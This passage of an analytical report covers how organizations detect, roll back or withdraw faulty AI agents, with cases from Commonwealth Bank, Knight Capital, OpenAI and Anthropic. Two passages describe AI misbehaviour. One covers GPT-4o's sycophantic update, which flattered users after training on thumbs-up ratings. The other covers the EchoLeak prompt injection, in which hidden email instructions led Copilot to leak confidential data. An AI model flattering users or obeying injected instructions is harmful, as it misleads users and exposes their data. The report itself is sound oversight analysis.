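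Companies therefore have to treat such errors differently from routine ones. A single leak can be strong evidence of a fault if sound agents hardly ever cause one. If a certain kind of leak is 20 times as probable with a faulty agent, one confirmed case gives a likelihood ratio of 20, more than Wald's test requires. Estimating that ratio is difficult because it requires understanding how the leak happened. The company also has to find out about the leak, and with 5% of cases under review, a customer will probably report it first.

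Problems are also hard to detect when they affect only one type of case. Suppose refunds make up 10% of cases, and the agent's error rate on refunds rises from 2% to 12% while everything else stays at 2%. The overall rate is again 3%, and a random sample of all cases again takes months to reveal the change. Reviewers who looked only at refunds would need about 35 of them, which is less than a week's work, but they would have to know to check refunds. If the company instead tests 20 case types separately, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%.

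The mix of simple and hard cases can also change while the agent stays the same. If the agent makes serious errors in 1% of simple cases and 6% of hard ones, its overall rate is 2% when a fifth of the cases are hard and 3% when two fifths are. Comparing the new rate with the old baseline would then lead the organization to withdraw the agent wrongly. It is just as easy to make the opposite error when comparing the agent with staff. If the agent takes over the simple cases, staff are left with the hard ones, so their error rate rises and the agent looks better by comparison than it is.

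Reviewers also miss some errors, which increases the number of cases needed. If they overlook 30% of serious errors, the observed rates are 1.4% and 2.1% instead of 2% and 3%, and the required sample grows from 1,400 cases to about 2,000. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 experienced developers who supervise coding agents. The developers found agent-written code hard to review, and some treated passing tests as a guarantee that it was correct. Twelve of the 17 worked at the same large technology company, so the interviews can't establish how common these problems are, but they suggest that some of the 50 reviews a week may not be thorough.

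### What companies actually measure

These calculations apply to a company that reviews a random sample every week and knows its baseline. Few companies seem to be in that position. As part of the AlphaEval project, Lu and colleagues surveyed 27 AI product companies linked to a startup accelerator between December 2025 and January 2026. After a model update or a change of instructions, 63% had low confidence that the new version was better, 7.4% had none, and 25.9% had high confidence. The survey also found that 25.9% of the companies had no explicit evaluation criteria.

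A third of the companies relied only on a small set of "golden samples", example cases with known good answers, and inspected the results by hand. This can catch a gross failure but not a rise in the serious error rate from 2% to 3%. With 50 samples, an agent with a 3% rate would make no serious errors 22% of the time, compared with 36% for an agent with a 2% rate, so a clean result hardly favors one rate over the other. In 70.4% of the companies, developers did the testing as a side task. Another 11.1% depended entirely on feedback from users after release, so they would find an error only after it had affected a customer who reported it.

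The survey is small, and nearly a third of the companies were still testing a concept or running an internal pilot. The surveyed companies build AI products, so they probably have better access to technical staff than a company that buys an agent. If they can't tell whether an update helped, their customers probably can't either.

Pan and colleagues found somewhat more checking, and they describe 74% of deployed agents as depending primarily on human evaluation. The question, which had 31 answers, allowed more than one choice, so the figure means only that 74% used human evaluation, perhaps alongside other methods. About half (52%) used a second AI model as a judge, and 42% used fixed rules.

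Human evaluation could make detection much faster than the 50-review example suggests. Many of these agents only propose an action, which an expert then approves or rejects. If approvers check each case properly and the company counts their rejections, it can collect the 1,400 reviewed cases in under two weeks. If approval is a formality, even a large number of reviews provides almost no information.

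Some of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed have an AI judge assign a confidence score to each output. Experts then review the low-confidence outputs and a random selection of the rest. This focuses the experts' time on the outputs most likely to be wrong, but the error rate among those outputs isn't the agent's overall error rate. To estimate the overall rate, the company has to weight each group's error rate by its share of all outputs, or use only a random sample of all outputs. Otherwise, the agent will seem to have gotten worse when the judge has only become stricter.

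The weakest part of evaluation is the baseline. Only 39% compared their agent with a non-agent alternative such as existing software or human staff, and 26% said no meaningful baseline existed. One team's human-resources agent had replaced a mixture of people and software, so there was no single earlier system to compare it with. A company in this position can tell whether its agent has become worse over time, but not whether it is worse than the alternative, which is what the decision to withdraw depends on.

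### Fewer calls at Commonwealth Bank

A company can also measure something precisely and draw the wrong conclusion. In June 2025 Commonwealth Bank of Australia introduced a voice bot on its customer enquiries line. According to iTnews' *CBA AI 'voice bot' deployment linked to review of 45 roles*, the bot identified what callers wanted and passed them to a specialist where necessary. In late July the bank announced that it no longer needed 45 customer service jobs. The bank's reason, ITPro reported, was that the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week.

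The Finance Sector Union disputed this. Its *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong* says that calls were increasing and that the bank was offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer phones. The union took the bank to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal, because the bank would not disclose its call volumes. In August the bank reversed the decision and apologized. iTnews' *CBA to keep roles it had reviewed after installing AI bot* quotes a bank spokesperson saying that the initial assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations". That statement is less specific than the union's account, which says that managers also admitted overlooking that a rise in calls would last for months.

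Both sides' figures could be correct, because the bot may have handled 2,000 calls a week that staff would otherwise have taken while total calls rose for other reasons. In that case, the bank knew something about the bot's effect but still needed to know how much work remained for staff.

The reduction of 2,000 calls a week was also under 1% of the total. The contact centre took about 50,000 calls a day, according to Microsoft, which had been working with the bank on a new customer service platform since early 2024. Ordinary swings in demand could easily hide a reduction that small or cause a similar one. Information Age reported that the contact centre had 2,400 staff, which works out to roughly 100 to 150 calls per employee each week. At that rate, 2,000 calls were the work of about 14 to 19 people, not 45. This is only a rough check because the two figures come from different sources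 and dates, but the bank could have done a better one in an afternoon. Calls that a bot can resolve are also likely to be shorter than average, which would reduce the number of jobs further.

The bank already had evidence against its assessment in its overtime and staffing records. The delay came from the last part of detection lag, getting someone with authority to accept the finding, which took a union and a tribunal case. Most of the 45 employees' counterparts at other companies would not have had a union or a tribunal case.

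The bank reversed a staffing decision but did not announce that it was withdrawing the bot. When iTnews reported the reversal, it still described the bot as triaging calls. It is unclear what happened to the bot afterwards. Microsoft's account of the new platform describes voice bots as a future extension and doesn't mention the earlier one.

The bank now publicizes a different measure. Tarre (2026), in *CommBank rolls out Microsoft-built customer service AI*, reports that about 84.6% of self-service messaging interactions in May 2026 were "resolved end to end" within the messaging channel. Depending on how "resolved" is defined, this figure could include customers who gave up and visited a branch, since they could look the same in the messaging data as customers who got an answer unless the bank checks for repeat contacts in other channels.

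### Why users' impressions are a poor substitute

Asking the people who work with an agent is faster than reviewing 1,400 cases, but they can be wrong even about whether it helps or hurts. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment by METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen developers listed real tasks in software projects they knew well, and the researchers randomly decided, for each of the 246 tasks, whether the developer could use AI tools. Beforehand, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they believed it had cut it by 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer.

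The slowdown was measured with tools from early 2025 and probably no longer holds. METR started a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. In February, METR (2026) reported that AI reduced the time by 18% for the returning developers (confidence interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase) and by 4% for the new ones (from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase). Both intervals include zero. METR thinks the true speedup is probably larger, because many developers declined to take part or held back tasks they did not want to do without AI.

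People may have kept overestimating how much AI helps them after the slowdown ended. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, whose median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast. Their median estimates of the gain in the value of their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times depending on the question. The difference may be because people use AI for additional tasks that are quick but not worth much, such as building a dashboard that nobody needs. METR's own employees, who know about the earlier experiment, gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR also looked closely at seven people who had reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could examine public work from two of them, and concluded that both had overstated the gain. No experiment measured the respondents' output, so the size of the error is unknown.

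At Commonwealth Bank, by contrast, the staff were right and the official assessment was wrong. This may be because the bank's employees described things they could see, such as overtime and team leaders answering phones, while METR's developers had to estimate how long a task would have taken without AI, which nobody observed. A manager who suspects the support agent is performing badly will probably learn more by asking employees which of its cases they had to redo this week than by asking whether it saves them time.

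METR's second experiment also required developers to do some of their work without AI, which they increasingly refused to do. Between 30% and 50% of them said they were withholding some tasks, and one completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. Any company with a popular agent will have the same problem, including the support company if it wants a current human baseline. If it still sends 50 cases a week to staff at random, it will need 60 weeks to collect the 3,000 human cases for a full comparison. If it sends them none, it has to rely on old records from a time when the customers, products and mix of cases were different.

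## What do software and model rollbacks show about acting on weak evidence?

The support company would need months of reviews to establish that its agent's serious error rate had risen from 2% to 3%. Software teams often reverse a change within minutes or hours, before anyone knows what is wrong with it. Their evidence is usually no better than the support company's, but they have arranged their work so that a mistaken rollback does little harm.

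### Why software teams roll back on suspicion

At Google, a team that reasonably suspects an error in a new release returns to the previous version before investigating. Hilton (2017), in *Reliable releases and rollbacks*, explains that nobody questions a rollback as long as the team records the problem it saw. Hilton advises against releasing a quick fix instead. The previous version has at least already run with real users, whereas programmers make mistakes under pressure, and Google has seen hurried fixes that did nothing or made things worse.

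Under the cost rule, suspicion can be enough to justify a rollback. Suppose the support agent's vendor releases a new version, and the company can still use the old one. If the new version is good, it saves $500 a week. If it is bad, it makes ten extra serious errors a week, for a net loss of $19,500. An investigation takes a week, and rolling back costs $500 of an engineer's time. The company should roll back if the chance that the version is bad exceeds (500 + 500) / (500 + 19,500), or 5%. If rolling back took $9,500 of work, the threshold would be 50%, even though the evidence about the new version would be the same.

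Rollbacks stay easy only if somebody maintains the procedure. Hilton recommends that a team that hasn't rolled back for a few weeks do so while nothing is wrong, to check that the procedure still works. Database changes are a common obstacle because the old software may not be able to handle data in the new format. Google's remedy is to first release an intermediate version that can handle the new format but has no new features. If the next version fails, the team can return to the intermediate one without changing the database.

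Teams also limit how many people a bad release can reach. In a canary release, they send a small share of traffic to the new version and compare its performance with that of the old one. Google's *Canarying Releases* gives the example of a version that fails 20% of requests. If it receives 5% of the traffic, the overall failure rate is only 1%. The small share protects most users but makes the fault hard to see in the overall figures, so the team has to record errors separately for each version. Running both versions at once is also safer than comparing performance before and after a change, when a difference between weekends and working days could look like a fault. Davidovich and Chamley's *Canary analysis* reports that the navigation app Waze estimates canary releases can prevent a quarter of its incidents.

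A canary release is much better at catching large failures than small ones. For the support agent, a 5% canary would send 50 cases a week to the new version. If reviewers found two serious errors in the first ten cases, the likelihood ratio for a 20% error rate against the usual 2% would be about 20, and the company could stop on the first day. If the new version's error rate were 3%, the canary would limit the damage to one extra error every two weeks, but the company would need more than a year to detect the difference.

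Even an easy rollback has drawbacks. Google warns that a team that defines acceptable behavior too strictly will reject sound releases. Google Cloud (2018) points out that when a team stops releasing but keeps writing new features, the unreleased changes pile up, and some of the later releases almost inevitably break. A company that keeps refusing updates to its agent may face the same problem when it has to accept several at once.

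### Error budgets

Developers who want to release new features and engineers responsible for reliability tend to disagree about how much risk to take. At Google, the two sides agree in advance on how much failure is acceptable, which *Embracing Risk* calls the error budget. With a reliability target of 99.9%, a service that receives a million requests in four weeks may fail 1,000 of them. Developers can keep releasing changes until the budget runs out, and then they stop and work on reliability. A monitoring system counts the failures, so the two sides can argue about the target once instead of arguing about every release. This works only if the reliability engineers have the authority to stop a launch.

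*Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) gives an example of such an agreement for an invented online game. If the game exceeds its budget over four weeks, the team halts all changes except security fixes and the most urgent repairs. If a single incident uses more than 20% of the budget, the team must hold a postmortem, or incident review. The chief technology officer settles disputes about the calculation. The policy focuses on changes because, according to Thurgood, they cause roughly 70% of outages. Google Cloud describes a more gradual policy that starts with automated alerts, then asks developers for help, and finally blocks releases if the 30-day budget is gone and nobody has found the cause.

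An error budget sets both the standard of evidence and the default action. When a service runs out of budget, releases normally stop, and nobody first has to show why the service is failing or that a particular release is to blame. The service itself normally keeps running, so this is a much milder step than withdrawal. But Google considers it appropriate to take a whole service down for some failures, such as a contacts app showing one user's private contacts to another. If the app only fails to display profile pictures, engineers can fix it while it runs.

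This is hard to apply to an agent mainly because its errors are hard to count. Monitoring software can count every failed web request, whereas the support company finds serious errors only in the 50 cases it reviews each week. Suppose it sets a budget of 2.5%, or five serious errors in the 200 cases it reviews over four weeks. An agent whose true rate is 2% would exceed this budget by chance in 21% of four-week periods, and one whose true rate is 3% would exceed it in only 56%. A test this unreliable may be acceptable for deciding whether to postpone the next update, but it is a poor basis for decommissioning the agent.

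### Knight Capital and the wrong diagnosis

In August 2012 the American brokerage Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after a faulty software release, and one of its attempts to reverse the release made the problem worse (SEC, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, 2013). Knight agreed to pay $12 million without admitting or denying the US securities regulator's findings (SEC, 2013).

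Knight was preparing its order router, the software that sends customers' orders to exchanges, for a new trading program. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker, that had once activated a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005, Knight moved the counter that signaled to Power Peg when an order was complete, and did not retest the function. When Knight installed the new code in July 2012, a technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.

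On August 1, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth server, the flag activated Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it no longer had a working counter. Within about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders had led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

While the system was still trading, Knight's staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. Incoming orders still had the flag, so Power Peg started running on those servers too. Going back to old software is usually safe because it used to work, but Knight restored the software without restoring the orders it was designed for. This recreated the combination that was already failing on the eighth server. The SEC order gives no figure for how much this step added to the loss.

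Disconnecting the router from the market would have stopped the erroneous orders whatever their cause. The SEC found that Knight had not given its technology staff adequate guidance on when to do this, and had no procedure for halting the router when it behaved abnormally. The loss averaged about $10 million for each minute of trading. If a needless halt would have cost, say, $100,000 a minute in lost business, Knight should have disconnected the router once it saw about a 1% chance that the orders were erroneous. When the market opened at 9:30, senior staff saw unusually large positions accumulating, which was surely enough evidence. Starting at 8:01, an internal system had also sent 97 emails that named the router and the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

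Hilton's advice to roll back first therefore depends on having an intact earlier version. If a team doesn't know whether it has one, suspension is safer because it doesn't require a theory about the fault.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI had an intact earlier version of GPT-4o, then a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, when it updated the model in April 2025. The update made the model sycophantic, so it flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually full account of the evidence the company had before the launch.

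OpenAI checked the update in several ways before launching it. Its offline evaluations, which test a model on prepared questions, generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, which gave the new model to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of other users. The users who tried it seemed to like it. Expert testers also talked with the model at length, and some said its behavior felt slightly off, but they were mostly concerned about its tone and style and did not name sycophancy. OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy in its launch process, so it had to weigh good test results against a vague objection, and it decided to launch.

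The A/B test was weaker evidence than it seemed. The update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers. OpenAI thinks this, combined with other changes, weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The A/B test also measured thumbs-up ratings, among other things, so a model that had learned to please users would be expected to do well on it. The good result therefore did little to show whether the model was better or just more flattering. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the case, OpenAI conceded that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

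The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday, April 25. OpenAI spent the next two days monitoring early usage, user feedback and internal signals, and by Sunday it had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. It began a full rollback on Monday, April 28, which took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults.

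OpenAI then committed to blocking launches when "proxy measurements or qualitative signals" indicate problems in areas such as hallucination, deception or personality, even if metrics such as A/B tests look good. It also added sycophancy evaluations to its launch process and planned an optional early testing phase for some releases.

The commitment seems sensible because postponing the update would have delayed whatever improvement it offered by some days, while launching it exposed a large share of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users to its flaws. But we can't tell from this case alone how much weight testers' impressions deserve. If testers object to 60% of bad updates and 30% of good ones, an objection has a likelihood ratio of 2 and raises a 10% probability that an update is bad to only about 18%. OpenAI has not published how often its testers object to good updates. If they do so often,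 the new policy will also delay many good updates.

### Three changes to Claude Code

A year later, Anthropic took much longer to reverse three changes to Claude Code, its coding agent. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on April 23, 2026, gives their exact dates.

On March 4 Anthropic reduced the default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks before it answers, from high to medium because some users had waited so long that the program appeared frozen. Anthropic's tests had shown much shorter waits and slightly lower intelligence at medium effort, but it misjudged how much users would mind the loss. When they complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent, Anthropic first tried to fix the problem by making the setting easier to find. Most users kept the medium default, which was weak evidence that they were satisfied, because people often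 leave defaults alone. Anthropic restored the higher setting on April 7, after 34 days.

On March 26 Anthropic released a change meant to clear the model's old reasoning once when a user resumed a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, it cleared the reasoning on every later turn as well. Claude Code kept working, but increasingly without access to its reasons for what it was doing. The change had passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated experiments made the bug harder to reproduce inside the company, and engineers needed over a week to find the cause. They fixed it on April 10, 15 days after the release. Anthropic later had two of its models review the faulty code. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had access to all the relevant code, and Opus 4.6 did not.

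On April 16, Anthropic added a system prompt instruction that limited the text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100. Weeks of internal testing had shown no decline. During an investigation, Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations while removing individual lines of the prompt, and one evaluation showed a 3% drop. Anthropic reversed the change on April 20. A 3% drop on one test among several is modest evidence, but the only drawback of removing the instruction was longer answers.

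Anthropic had been investigating users' complaints since early March. It says that it could not at first distinguish them from normal variation in feedback, and that neither its evaluations nor its staff's use of the product reproduced the problems. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) notes that symptoms varied widely depending on when people used the product and which features they relied on. The reasoning-effort change and the memory bug overlapped for 12 days. The prompt change came six days after the memory bug was gone, so some users would have seen Claude Code recover and then get worse again.

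The delay also hurt Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reported that several users had cancelled their subscriptions, that a senior AI executive at the chipmaker AMD had called the tool unusable for complex engineering, and that users felt "gaslit" by the company's responses. Anthropic has since promised that more of its staff will use the public version. For changes that might reduce intelligence, it also promised broader evaluations, gradual rollouts and soak periods, which allow time for faults to appear before a change is released more widely.

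### The 2025 infrastructure bugs

Anthropic had run into similar trouble in August and September 2025, when three bugs in the systems that run its models made some answers worse. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes a routing error that began on August 5 and initially sent 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers. On August 29 a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic made the error much more common. In the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). Complaints rose sharply on August 29, but Anthropic had no clear way to link them to recent changes and did not immediately connect them to the traffic change.

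The other two bugs began about August 25. A misconfiguration occasionally inserted Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. A fault in a compiler, the software that translates code for particular chips, sometimes excluded the most probable next word from the model's choices. Anthropic had removed a workaround that was hiding the compiler fault because it believed the underlying problem was solved.

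Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. In *Model output quality* (2025), posted on its status page, Anthropic thanked users for the detailed reports that had helped it isolate the bugs.

But people who complain that a model has become worse often turn out to be wrong, as the programmer and blogger Willison (2025) observes in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*. A company that reversed a change whenever users complained would reverse many good ones. It would also need to know which change to reverse. Hilton's policy assumes that the team can compare errors by version, but Anthropic had several changes in progress and mixed reports about all of them.

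In one case Anthropic did act without proof. For Sonnet 4, it took the precaution of rolling back the code that had exposed the compiler fault, even though it could not reproduce the fault in that model. It then switched to a more exact method of choosing words across its systems and accepted a small loss of efficiency.

The table gives the time from the start of each fault, or from the end of the rollout in OpenAI's case, to the start of its reversal.

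| Case | First signal | Decisive evidence | Time to reversal | What had hidden the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital, 2012 | 97 automated emails before the market opened | Large unexplained positions at the opening | About 45 minutes until the orders stopped | Staff did not treat the emails as alerts |
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Some testers felt the model was slightly off | Two days of user feedback and usage data | 3 days, plus 1 to complete | No sycophancy evaluation, and an A/B test that favored pleasing answers |
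| Claude routing error, 2025 | User complaints | Engineers traced the misrouted requests | 30 days | It affected under 1% of requests at first |
| Claude stray characters, 2025 | User complaints | Engineers found the misconfiguration | 3 days for Opus models, 8 for Sonnet 4 | Symptoms were occasional and mixed with those of other bugs |
| Claude compiler fault, 2025 | User complaints | Engineers traced it for Haiku 3.5; never reproduced for Sonnet 4 | About 10 days for Haiku 3.5, 18 for Opus 3 | It came and went with unrelated conditions |
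| Claude Code reasoning effort, 2026 | Complaints of lower intelligence | More customers said they preferred the higher setting | 34 days | Nothing; Anthropic knew the tradeoff and misjudged it |
| Claude Code memory bug, 2026 | Complaints of forgetfulness and repetition | Engineers found the cause in the code | 15 days | It affected only sessions that had been idle, and internal experiments masked it |
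| Claude Code length limits, 2026 | Complaints already under investigation | A 3% drop on one evaluation in a broader set | 4 days | The first evaluations showed no decline |

In most of these cases, deciding to reverse the change took longer than reversing it. OpenAI was able to act quickly partly because all users received its update within two days and the symptom was easy to recognize. The two longest delays involved a fault that at first affected few requests and a change that Anthropic had made on purpose. The companies chose to explain these cases in public, so they don't include faults that nobody traced.

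More recent rollbacks have been fast too. *Big Tech keeps shipping AI features it has to yank days later* (Stan, 2026) reports that Google withdrew an AI feature from Google Earth after a day in the summer of 2026, and that Meta withdrew a photo tool from Instagram after a week. People could still use both products without these features. It is harder for an organization to withdraw an agent that has taken over necessary work.

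### What carries over to an organization's own agent

A rollback does not reverse what the software has already done. When Knight's router stopped, the company still held about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions, and its losses came from those. A 5% canary release of the support agent would also issue real refunds and cancel real contracts. It would limit the number of mistakes, but a single mistake could still be serious, such as disclosing a customer's medical records.

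Google describes testing new software on copies of real requests and discarding its responses, so that users aren't affected. This works less well for agents. Suppose a company tests an agent that issues refunds. If the company blocks the refunds, the agent never receives the results of its actions, so the test covers little beyond the first step. If the company lets them through, customers receive two refunds. A simulated payment system would avoid both problems, but somebody has to build it and keep it realistic.

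An agent's stored memory can also carry a fault from one version to another. Suppose the new version of the support agent wrongly records that it may cancel a certain type of contract without asking the customer. If the company restores the old version but keeps the memory, the old version may read the note and make the same mistake. The company could then wrongly conclude that the new version was never at fault. If the two versions share a memory during a canary, the old version can start making the new version's errors, which shrinks the measured difference between them. To avoid these problems, the company needs separate memories for the two versions and a copy of the memory from before the update. However, restoring that copy will also erase anything useful the agent has learned since.

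The old model may also no longer fit the work. The Executive Brief's *Sonnet 4.5 broke a JSON contract in production*, a second-hand account of an unnamed team, describes a system that turned employees' questions into database requests and produced several hundred reports a month. The team upgraded from Sonnet 4.0 to Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had advertised as "a drop-in replacement". The new model sometimes put the search filters in the wrong field, so a request for one region's sales could return the figures for every region. The team went back to Sonnet 4.0. Between the two deployments, however, it had connected the system to more services and approved those connections for use with Sonnet 4.5, so it had to retest them all with Sonnet 4.0 under time pressure. Even a rollback on the day of the upgrade would have required this retesting.

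Sometimes the vendor has removed the old model. *Don't Mistake Advancements for Improvement* (Hron, 2025) recounts how OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o and other older models without warning when it launched GPT-5 in 2025, then partly reversed the decision within days. A customer also can't undo a change the vendor makes inside its product. Users of Claude Code could select a higher reasoning effort themselves but had to wait for Anthropic to fix the memory bug.

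Even when both versions are available, the better choice may depend on the task. In July 2026, Microsoft (2026) reported that Anthropic's Sonnet 5 used more tokens (the units in which vendors measure and bill text) than the older Sonnet 4.6 and gave worse results on most of the test scenarios. But on three tasks that involved upgrading old code, Sonnet 5 passed one of Microsoft's checks in every run, while Sonnet 4.6 passed it in 60% of runs. A full rollback to Sonnet 4.6 would have made the upgrade work worse. A company that can assign tasks to different versions can roll back only the tasks that got worse, if it has measured each task separately.

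If an agent replaced people, the company may have no earlier version to restore, because the team has moved to other work or left. The company can keep some of those people available, much as some software teams run two complete copies of a system so that they can switch back at once. Google notes that this takes twice the resources. Whether a reserve team is worth paying for depends on how strong a suspicion the company expects to face. In the earlier example, keeping a bad agent loses $900,000 over a year and withdrawing a good one loses $100,000. Suppose a reserve team would cut the switching cost from $400,000 to nothing. At a 30% suspicion, a company without the reserve should keep the agent, at an average loss of $270,000, while a company with the reserve should withdraw it, at an average loss of $70,000. The reserve is then worth $200,000. At a 5% suspicion, both companies should keep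 the agent, so the reserve saves nothing. The company has to decide whether to pay for the reserve before it knows how strong its suspicion will be.

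## What records does the case for withdrawal need, and how do incident reviews use them?

A software team can roll back on suspicion because a mistaken rollback does little harm. Permanently removing an agent that has replaced people takes a stronger case, and a company can build that case only from records it kept before anyone had doubts. Suppose a customer complains in November that the support agent cancelled her contract in June. To find out what went wrong, a reviewer has to reconstruct the following:

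| What to reconstruct | Records needed | What stays unknown without them |
|---|---|---|
| The version | Model, system prompt and settings on that day | Whether the error followed an update |
| The steps taken | The trace, with inputs, tool calls and outputs | Whether the customer had in fact asked to cancel |
| The permissions | Access rights and credentials at the time | Whether narrower access would have prevented the error |
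| Human approval | Who approved, what they saw and how long they took | Whether the approver had a real chance to catch it |
| The outcome | Refunds, complaints and corrections linked to the case | How much harm the error did |
| The alternative | A second handling of the same case by staff or an earlier version | Whether withdrawing the agent would have helped |

Software can store most of this automatically, but no log contains the last item because the alternative never handled the case. The company can approximate it by giving old cases to staff who don't know what the agent decided. It should mix in cases that nobody complained about, because otherwise the staff will know something went wrong and look for it, which they wouldn't do in ordinary work.

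### What kind of cause?

The same wrong cancellation can have any of several causes, which call for different decisions. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, divide them into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors. System factors come from how developers built or configured the agent, including its training data, system prompt and scaffolding (the code that connects the model to its tools). Contextual factors come from the situation, such as an ambiguous request, an unavailable tool or a web page containing malicious instructions. Cognitive errors are flaws in how the agent handled its inputs, such as overlooking or misinterpreting information, choosing badly or carrying out a good choice incorrectly. Here "cognitive" describes observable behavior and doesn't imply that agents think as people do.

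A reviewer needs change logs and records from the scaffolding to test for a system factor. Testing for a contextual factor requires the user's request, the information the agent retrieved and the state of its tools. The agent's actions and written reasoning can help test for every kind of cause, but the reasoning does not always reflect how the model arrived at its output.

Ezell and colleagues give the example of a support agent that normally checks a customer's order history but offers generic advice when the order system refuses further requests. If human staff would use the same system, they would have the same trouble, so these errors are not a reason to return the work to human staff. A reviewer without the tool logs would count the errors against the agent.

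Customers often can't get the records they need from a vendor. EchoLeak was a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions. Microsoft fixed it after researchers reported it. Ezell and colleagues point out that the public notices describe what happened but not why Copilot followed the instructions, so outsiders can't judge whether the fix was adequate. A company deciding whether to keep Copilot had to rely on Microsoft's assurance that it was.

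Traces can also be deleted before anyone needs them. In 2025, Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. Under agreements with some customers, it stored nothing. The support company may need four to seven months to notice a rise in serious errors, and by then a 30-day record would contain no cases from around the time of the change. The company therefore has to keep its own traces for longer than it takes to notice such a rise, and the law may also set a minimum. Ezell and colleagues recommend longer storage for agents that make purchases or help with financial decisions. Long storage also means holding customers' private messages, so the company has to pay for redaction and access controls.

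Other companies' incidents are a poor substitute for an organization's own records. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) collected 487 public records of agent-related events in *The Agent Incident Registry*. A generative AI agent acted in 336 of them, and 81 of those (24%) involved actual harm. They caution that this share describes their collection, not how risky deployed agents are.

### Finding the step at fault

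Reading a long trace takes an expert's time, so researchers have tried using AI models to find the error. In 2025 Zhang and colleagues introduced Who&When, a benchmark of failed traces labeled with the responsible agent and the decisive mistake. They tried giving a model the whole trace, showing it one step at a time, and having it repeatedly halve the trace to narrow the search. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) reports that even leading models were very poor at finding the step with the decisive mistake.

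Newer models do better, but not well enough to replace a reviewer. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested several of them on the same benchmark. On long traces (29 steps on average), Claude Opus 5 identified the responsible agent 82% of the time. The best score for identifying the exact step was 39%, by Opus 4.8. On short traces (nine steps on average), the best step score was 52%, by GPT-5.6 Terra. All the long-trace scores are multiples of 1/28, which suggests the test included only 28 long traces. The 39% would then be 11 correct answers, with a 95% confidence interval from about 24% to 58%.

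Language models may do poorly at finding the faulty step in a trace partly because of how researchers ask them. Zheng and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of small open models. For one model, Qwen 7B, the classifier found the faulty step in 48% of short traces, while the model's own answers were right at most 14% of the time.

Accuracy in finding the faulty step is much higher on artificial failures than on natural ones. In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a system that found the exact step in 91% of 6,257 failures that researchers had created by inserting errors. On two sets of natural failures, it found the step only 27% and 37% of the time. Inserted errors may stand out for superficial reasons, since the system still scored 87% on them with the content words masked. On agent software that was not in its training data, its average accuracy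 on inserted errors fell to 55%. A company buying such a tool should ask what kind of failures the vendor tested it on.

The tool can still save some reading. In one of the natural sets, where traces average about nine steps, the faulty step was among the system's first three choices 78% of the time, compared with 35% for random choices.

Even experts can disagree about which step was decisive. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) defines the failure step as the earliest one after which every feasible continuation would have failed. Reviewers can't try every continuation, so they have to judge whether the agent could still have recovered.

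Finding the faulty step mainly helps a company decide what to repair or which permission to remove. It matters less for deciding whether to withdraw the agent, which depends on how often the agent fails compared with the alternative. A company could show that its agent makes twice as many serious errors as staff without locating the faulty step in any trace.

### What the evidence costs

Suppose an expert review takes ten minutes and costs $10. The 1,400 reviews needed to distinguish a 3% error rate from a known 2% baseline then cost $14,000. If the company also has to measure its staff's error rate, it needs about 6,000 reviews, which cost $60,000. Storage, privacy work and the time staff spend assembling records add to these costs. The company would also have to give 3,000 cases to staff. The agent saves $100,000 a year on 50,000 cases, or $2 a case, so this adds only about $6,000.

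These sums are small compared with the cost of waiting. A bad agent costs this company $18,000 a week, so the company would lose $504,000 over the 28 weeks of the slow test. The agent closes 1,400 cases in a week and a half. If the company has kept the traces, six people could review that many in about a week, for the same $14,000. Errors that are discovered only when a customer objects would still take longer to find.

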